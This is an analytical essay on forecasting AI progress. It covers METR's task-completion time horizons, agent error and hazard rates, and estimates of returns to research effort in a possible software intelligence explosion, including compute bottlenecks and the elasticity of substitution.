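| Year | Steps if the error rate halves every year | Steps if it falls by 0.25 points every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 69 |
| 1 | 138 | 92 |
| 2 | 277 | 138 |
| 3 | 554 | 277 |
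| 4 | 1,109 | no finite value |

If an AI system's error rate halves every year, the length of the tasks it can complete grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. If a second system's error rate falls in a straight line and reaches exactly zero in year 4, its task length becomes infinite that year, which is a finite-time singularity. Until then, the second system completes shorter tasks than the first, and in year 4 their accuracies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A steady percentage fall in errors is therefore no reason to expect a singularity.

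### How METR measures the time horizon

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR measures their length by the time a person needs. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group fits a curve to the agent's results, which can be written as

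success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't cover everything a professional does in two hours. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows it well. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work.

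In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The last rate amounts to about seventeenfold growth a year. If errors per step shrank only as fast as reducible prediction error does in the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the computing power would lengthen the tasks a system can complete by only about half. Falling prediction error alone therefore probably doesn't explain the trend.

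The new tasks also changed the estimates for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, which accounts for some of the apparent speed-up.

METR's test soon became too easy to measure newer models reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that this task set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

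In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

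### How much the fit matters

The time horizon depends on the fitted curve as well as on the agent. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its method that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. METR also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take people only a few minutes. In one check, METR's analyst changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. The fitted curve no longer had to account for failures on short tasks, so it could drop more steeply, and it crossed 50% sooner.

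METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. About 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length, which leaves a lot of room for mistakes on the longest tasks. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger uncertainty.

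A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI systems, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A series of models would seem to improve faster while passing through the 2-to-30-minute range, even if their underlying ability improved at a constant pace.

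The growth of the horizon over several years is too large for these problems to explain away. They matter more when judging whether growth is accelerating, because that depends on the last few models, where the measurements are worst. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80% horizon has jumped less recently than the 50% horizon.

### Half-lives and the cost of reliability

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often at longer tasks. An agent might have the same chance of making a fatal error for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day would have a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of finishing both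 Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length nearly four years after the 50% horizon did. If they double every 89 days, the delay would be about 18 months.

Early data roughly fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 compared with the predicted 0.32. But people did better on long tasks than a constant error rate allows. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. One possible reason is that people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes.

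Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, in which the error rate may rise or fall during a task:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The constant s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the error rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the error rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant error rate.

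Replacing a constant error rate with Hamilton's curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference at high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant error rate gives it a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6 gives 37 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

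This supports part of Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success can't show whether AI is reliable. He goes too far in saying that it doesn't address reliability at all, because an agent that fails less often on tasks of every length will have a longer horizon. But nobody can read a 99% horizon off the published chart. METR says measuring one directly would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

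### Do errors lead to more errors?

If the error rate falls as a task goes on, agents may be settling into the task and recovering from their mistakes, or the fall may come from averaging over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant error rate within each task. About 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 7% of those still going fail in the eleventh, because by then nearly all attempts at the harder tasks have failed.

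*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem affects every curve of the kinds METR and Hamilton use. However precise the data, such a curve can't rule out an error rate that rises during each task. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can provide the missing information, because if tasks of equal length differ widely in difficulty, an agent will tend to pass and fail the same ones every time.

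METR's records show this pattern. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same constant error rate, requiring four successes in four attempts would reduce the 50% horizon by a factor of 4. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that this requirement reduces the horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4.

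When Zhao applied the test to METR's older data, the results for five leading models suggested that the error rate rises at some stage of a task, the opposite of Hamilton's reading. This conclusion relies on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the newer data it depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also acknowledges that human time may be only a loose measure of difficulty. Researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

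In an experiment of this kind, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

Accuracy also dropped from turn to turn, and the team tested why by planting errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. Making models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering did. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer immediately, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. So a fixed p describes at least some models poorly, and how a model works can affect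 its horizon more than its size does.

### Can error repair give the trend a date?

If an agent can fix its own errors, only the ones it leaves unfixed make it fail a task. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of steps and fixes nine out of ten. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is 693 steps, compared with 69 if it fixed none. If the error rate and the share of errors left unfixed both halve every year, the horizon quadruples every year.

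That is faster growth, but still exponential. The trend becomes super-exponential only if the effective error rate takes less and less time to halve. This could happen for a while if agents learned to repair errors while also making steadily fewer of them. For the horizon to become infinite on some date, the effective error rate would have to reach zero by then.

Voting among copies is another kind of repair. If three copies make errors independently on 1% of steps and the majority decides, the error rate drops to about 0.03% and the horizon rises to about 2,300 steps. More copies would extend it much further. But if every copy fails on the same one step in a thousand, the horizon can't exceed 693 steps, however many copies vote. GPT-5's consistent failures on a third of tasks suggest that shared weaknesses are common. Sinha and colleagues also found that pooling answers from several runs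 did not match the gain from a larger model.

An AI system could be better than people at everything and still have a finite time horizon on METR's measure. Some forecasters argue that the horizon must become infinite, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point, because such a system should be able to finish any task that people can finish, however long. But the measure is based on the agent's own success rate, not on whether it beats a person, and people's success rates also fall as tasks get longer.

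The basic objection is that no complex system is perfectly reliable. An agent that succeeded on 99% of tasks lasting a million years would succeed on fewer tasks lasting ten million, because a longer task could consist of ten of the shorter ones. If the effective error rate can't fall below some level above zero, the horizon is finite. But that level may be too low to matter in practice. With one fatal error per million steps, an agent would still have a 50% chance of completing a task of 693,000 steps. The objection therefore counts against a singularity but hardly against very long tasks.

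METR's data so far show no sign of a date at which AI time horizons would become infinite. In its original study, which covered models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. The faster growth since 2024 is compatible with a second exponential.

### When only the measure becomes infinite

Even a horizon that did reach infinity might not mark any great event. Ord borrows a distinction from physics between infinities that come from the choice of coordinates and those that remain in any coordinates. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it was of the first kind, unlike the infinity at the centre.

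The average time between failures likewise becomes infinite when accuracy rises only slightly, from 99.99-something per cent to 100%. Ord sees nothing paradoxical in that, and simple machines and programs already do some narrow jobs without error. An infinite METR horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test. The system could still be slow to learn from new experience or poor at original work, and another system could solve harder problems with less computing power.

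Measuring an AI agent by the longest tasks on which it outperforms people can also produce an infinity. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope β of 0.5, and an agent has a horizon of 6 hours and a steeper slope of 0.8. The agent does better on tasks up to about 60 hours, where both succeed 14% of the time. If the agent's slope falls to 0.6 with the same horizon, the crossing point moves to about 6,100 hours, where both succeed less than 2% of the time. If it falls to 0.5, matching people's, the crossing point is infinite. By this measure the agent would have reached a singularity, though its success rate on six-hour tasks would still be 50%.

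### What fewer errors are worth

The value of greater accuracy may also rise once and then level off. Felten argued this in a post on Freedom to Tinker, for jobs such as recognising faces, where an AI system's error rate falls exponentially and people's stays the same. The AI adds nothing until it overtakes people, because until then they can do the job better. Its value then climbs quickly and levels off as fewer errors are left to remove.

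If people get 5% of cases wrong and the AI's error rate halves every year, the AI makes half of all its remaining possible improvement in the first year after it matches human accuracy, and 94% within four years. Over a long period, this looks like a single step. Felten admits that the model is incomplete, since doing one job better can make other jobs easier.

His curve describes a job of fixed length, and the sharp rise comes later for longer jobs. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent finishes a ten-step task 90% of the time and almost never finishes one of a thousand steps. At 99.99%, it finishes the thousand-step task 90% of the time, but has little room left to improve on the ten-step task. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a task's value may grow with its length, since employers often pay people for their time. If so, greater accuracy could keep producing sharp rises for as long as there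 are longer tasks worth doing.

Whether employers get this value depends on how their work differs from the tests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that METR's tasks are automatically scored, involve no other people or agents, and rarely punish a mistake. That mistakes are rarely punished is a serious gap for the precision argument, which is about tasks that one mistake can ruin. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of real work tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

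Low reliability can be good enough when results are easy to check. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and an automatic test can pick out the attempt that worked. Much of AI research consists of experiments with a measurable result, so it may need less reliability than surgery or accounting. But extra attempts don't help with problems that the agent fails every time, and nobody has an automatic test for whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

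### From longer tasks to faster research

A longer horizon does not by itself speed up the next improvement. Ord notes that it measures duration and not speed, so even an infinite one need not shorten the time it takes to build a successor. The precision argument therefore needs a link from reliability to research. If H is the horizon and its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to H^a, then

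dH/dt = gH^(1+a)

where g is a constant. This is the power law again, so any a above zero gives a finite-time singularity unless generation times have a minimum. The exponent a is what researchers would have to measure, and a chart of H against time can't isolate it, because spending and computing power have been rising as well.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tests part of the link directly. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that a better model can make the same people more productive at AI research. The study was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured result, so it doesn't show how much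 faster a whole research programme would go.

Another METR measure is research gain per dollar. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors to the contest needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up. METR let AI agents spend up to $10,000 per run on the contest's already highly optimised program. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%.

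Reliability would sustain its own growth only if such gains went into models that make fewer errors, and those models produced the next gains sooner. The last errors may be the hardest to remove. If each tenfold cut in the error rate takes ten times as much research as the one before, an AI workforce has to become ten times as productive with each cut just to keep the horizon growing at its present rate.

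## Can automated research outrun diminishing returns?

An AI workforce that has to become more productive just to keep up its pace is in the same position as human researchers. Economists describe that position with an equation for the production of ideas, which Ord's model also used:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

For AI, A is the quality of the software. If new algorithms reach the same performance with half the computing power, A has doubled. E is the effective amount of research labour. A larger λ means extra researchers add more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster.

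Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed workforce, growth slows as A rises. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. To keep growth steady, the workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) every time A doubles, which equals 2^(1/r), where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply across the industries, products and firms they studied. In their best-known example, the research needed to double the density of computer chips rose eighteenfold. Thorstad used this example to argue against the intelligence explosion.

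But falling research productivity does not imply a low r. Research effort on chips doubled about four times from 1971 to 2014. If chip density doubled every two years over that period, it doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. That figure is generous, because the research effort includes spending on equipment as well as people. Progress in chips still did not explode, because chips did not do the research on their successors and companies had to keep hiring engineers.

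r seems to be much lower for technology as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes r about 0.3. At that value, steady growth requires about nine times as many researchers each time the level of technology doubles. An r above 1 in AI software would therefore not show that technology in general could accelerate by itself.

### What full automation changes

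When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that halves the computing power each copy needs lets the chips run twice as many copies. E then doubles whenever A doubles, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = k^λ A^(λ−β)

As Ord found, the growth rate rises with A only if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1. Each doubling of A supplies twice as many researchers, while steady growth requires 2^(1/r) times as many. If r is 1.5, the requirement is only 1.6 times as many, and the surplus speeds up progress. If r is 0.8, the requirement is 2.4 times as many, and progress slows.

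This derivation treats better software as software that needs less compute to run. Better software can also make training more efficient, so that the same chips produce a more capable system instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues get E = kA here too, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency. They call this assumption "potentially questionable".

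The value of r describes what happens after full automation, not the initial jump when the automated workforce arrives. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost as much to run as today's. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), expect software progress to start out 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They put the chance that it would then accelerate further, at least initially, at about 60%. If r is below 1, the initial speed-up still happens but gradually fades.

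### How researchers estimate r

The basic method compares the growth of software quality with that of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the number of human researchers to represent effort. They concluded that software quality was probably growing faster than the research effort needed to sustain that growth.

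Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research output using existing estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given performance had fallen. They measured research input by counting the papers published each year in the relevant fields, although Chan and colleagues describe this measure as the number of unique authors. They combined the two using Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

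The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values below 1, at which automated research would slow down.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field grew about threefold. Weighting computing at two-thirds of the research input gives an r of about 0.96. If computing power for experiments stayed fixed, the same weighting would cut the other estimates to a third of their value.

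Chess provides better data than these fields because the ratings of chess programs record progress year by year instead of as a single average. Epoch AI researchers used these ratings in an earlier survey, which Epoch AI summarised in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The table includes their result, as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), and Tadepalli's own estimate. The last column shows how much research effort has to grow to keep the pace steady each time software quality doubles.

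| Estimate | Field or measure | Central r | Range | Growth in effort needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.3 times |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.9 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.8 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.7 times |
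| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 times |

Full automation would supply a factor of 2, which is enough in every row except chess. But most ranges extend both above and below 1, and the field with the best data has the lowest estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes from the earlier survey that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth in software, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

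### From today's pace to ten times the pace

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaging the estimates for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current doubling time for training efficiency.

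| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | Software quality | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 times today's |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 times |
| 4th | 2.0 months | 12.6 | 16 | 2.9 times |
| 6th | 1.2 months | 15.2 | 64 | 5.1 times |
| 9th | 16 days | 17.3 | 512 | 11 times |
| 20th | 19 hours | 18.9 | 1 million | 220 times |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of current progress takes about five weeks. If the doublings continued without limit, their lengths would add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or about 19 months, and software quality would then become infinite. Li and colleagues get the same result when 4.5 months is the length of the first doubling. They also show that if 4.5 months is instead the doubling time at the initial pace, progress speeds up during the first doubling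 and the date comes earlier, at 16.65 months.

Chan and colleagues do not predict a singularity after 19 months. They reject infinities and warn that economists have tested the equation only on growth of a few percent a year. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches its limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

The speed-up depends heavily on how much software has improved before r falls. In the model, the first nine doublings take 17 months instead of the roughly 40 they would take at today's pace, so progress is a little more than twice as fast overall. The next eleven take only seven weeks instead of more than four years. To compress years of advances into months, as in the group's definition of an intelligence explosion, r would have to stay above 1 well after software had become 500 times better.

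The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, r. Epoch AI's model of AI automation, *GATE* (2025), uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32. Its r of 1.25 is close to the 1.39 in the calculation above, but the difference between its exponents is only 0.08, compared with 0.39. With the same first doubling time, progress would take more than six years to become ten times faster, and software quality would have to improve about three-trillion-fold. A limit on software quality could easily end the acceleration before then.

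Ho and Whitfill warn that past data cannot determine λ and β separately, and hope only that their ratio is reliable. They consider a λ above 1 unrealistic. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which would imply that researchers help one another far more than they duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

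Uncertainty about r also makes an average date useless. Li and colleagues prove that if λ − β could be arbitrarily close to zero, the average wait for a singularity is infinite, even counting only the cases in which a singularity is certain to happen. A few cases with extremely long waits dominate the average.

### Software progress while computing power was growing

All these estimates come from a period when developers' computing power was also growing every year. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips, so gains that depended on growth in computing power should not count towards r.

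One study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In a later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without important innovations from that period. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold at small scale. Adding generous estimates for untested innovations still gave less than a hundredfold gain.

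They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power to reach a loose error target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. When extrapolated to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, this advantage grows to about 350-fold. Balancing model size and training text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended adds another factor of 3.7. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale, and together they account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

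The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The series includes no new discoveries, but an estimate of r based on the LSTM would count this apparent growth as software progress.

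The gains that did not depend on scale were only about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 9% a year. Tadepalli gives this figure little weight, but using it alone in his calculation would lower r from 1.07 to about 0.1.

That would probably be too pessimistic. A company with a fixed stock of today's chips could still discover another design as good as the transformer and benefit from it immediately at its existing scale. It would lose only the extra gains from using the design at larger scales. The LSTM comparison also extrapolates from models with fewer than 30 million parameters and leaves out the reasoning models developed since 2023.

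Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and assume that investment in computing drives progress in algorithms. In their model, a singularity from software alone is impossible. This is an assumption rather than a finding, though it is consistent with the steady growth of both computing power and time horizons from 2019 to 2025. Because chips and software improved together over that period, the data cannot show which view is right.

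### Who counts as a researcher?

Counts of papers or authors can miss much of the relevant research. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, an idea that owes much to computer vision research. Counting only language papers omits that research, but adding all vision papers brings in many that are irrelevant to language models. Papers also contain little information about the engineers who train models inside companies.

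Leaving some researchers out of the count biases the estimate of r only if their number grew at a different rate from the number counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

Using Tadepalli's figures, researchers can get an r well above 1 or below it from the same estimate of software progress, depending on what they count as research effort. He assumes that research labour at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives the r of 1.07. He also cites growth of only 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector, and using that figure would raise r to about 4.4. Counting computing power for experiments as part of the research effort would lower r to 0.8.

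### Cheaper researchers or better ones?

The size of an automated workforce depends most directly on the cost of running models, but most estimates of r use the cost of training them. Tadepalli gives half the weight to running costs. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), based on a small set of open models over less than two years.

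Even if running costs were known exactly, more copies of an AI system might not make up for its limited ability. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. Tadepalli makes the same point about people, objecting that the standard equation implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

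Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model, acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough. He ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of them, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli says the data are too noisy to treat the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

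There are also reasons to think r is higher than the measurements suggest:

- Most estimates cover only the main training run. They leave out improvements in later training and in the software that lets models use tools.
- A more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of weaker ones. If so, effective labour could more than double when A doubles.
- AI systems might find ways to learn more from small experiments, or make discoveries that need no experiments.

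The second reason could reverse the result for chess. If each doubling of A multiplies effective labour by 2^c instead of 2, acceleration requires c × r to exceed 1. With an r of 0.83, c must exceed 1.2, which means each doubling must increase effective labour at least 2.3-fold. But Ho and Whitfill note that measuring progress by intelligence could also lower r, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. Nobody has good data on how much research a given gain in intelligence adds.

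### An experiment that could measure the returns

A controlled experiment could estimate λ and β separately. Researchers would give teams of different sizes the same AI program to improve and the same amount of computing power. If λ is 1.40, a team twice as large should initially progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 0.4, as in *GATE*, it should progress only 1.3 times as fast.

They would then keep each team the same size and measure how long each doubling of the program's efficiency takes. Each doubling should take about twice as long as the last if β is 1.01, but only about a quarter longer if β is 0.32. A difference that large should be visible after a few doublings. To test the assumption that E rises in proportion to A, they would repeat the experiment with AI agents and let each improvement increase the agents' number or ability.

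METR (2026) has already measured part of this in the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates how performance rises with spending on people and on AI agents to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. METR puts the cost of another 1% improvement at about $2,500 in human labour, but that is the cost at only one point on the curve. Estimating r would require knowing how that cost rises as the program gets faster.

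Results from a small contest may not apply to research on the largest models. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Few organisations could afford the largest runs, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would settle the question. A commenter on their post would rather study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as any difficulty AI systems have learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job.

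Better records from AI companies would also help. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Without that breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how much progress came from more research labour and how much from more chips.

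## Could compute, hard tasks or training time block an explosion?

The estimates of r treat research effort as labour alone. But researchers also need chips for experiments, some tasks still need people, and new models take time to train before they can help. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the standard equation is likely to mislead far outside past conditions, partly because it leaves out such limits.

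An AI company needs chips to run AI researchers, do experiments and train new models, and it can have too few for any of the three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, treats these uses separately. If the stock of chips is fixed, a company that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left for the experiments they propose.

### Experiments need chips

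A shortage of computing power matters less if researchers can make up for it by choosing their experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Labour and computing power would then be substitutes. But if every promising idea needs a large test run, the two are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips only makes the wait for chips longer.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If labour and computing power have equal weight, effective research effort is

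F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is computing power for research and L is labour. The table keeps K at 1 and increases only the labour.

| Labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 7.5 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 17 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 512 | 2 | 1 |

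Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the condition for a software intelligence explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research effort has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so software progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

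They estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace labour with computing power should buy much more of it per employee. Doubling the relative wage raises computing power per employee sixfold if σ is 2.58, but barely changes it if σ is close to zero.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes computing power and labour strong substitutes. Their second estimate replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs about as large as the company's biggest training runs. This estimate is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

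The two answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, as one would expect if researchers can't do without such experiments.

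The second estimate is weaker evidence than it seems. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. The estimate therefore reflects how staff numbers changed with prices, not how many experiments companies ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

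The first estimate rests on better data, but it isn't secure either. It uses only 27 observations, one per company per year, and fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. They call the results of this check qualitatively similar, although the estimate was originally above 1 and 0.89 is below it by about the margin of error. Taking the size of training runs into account also changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

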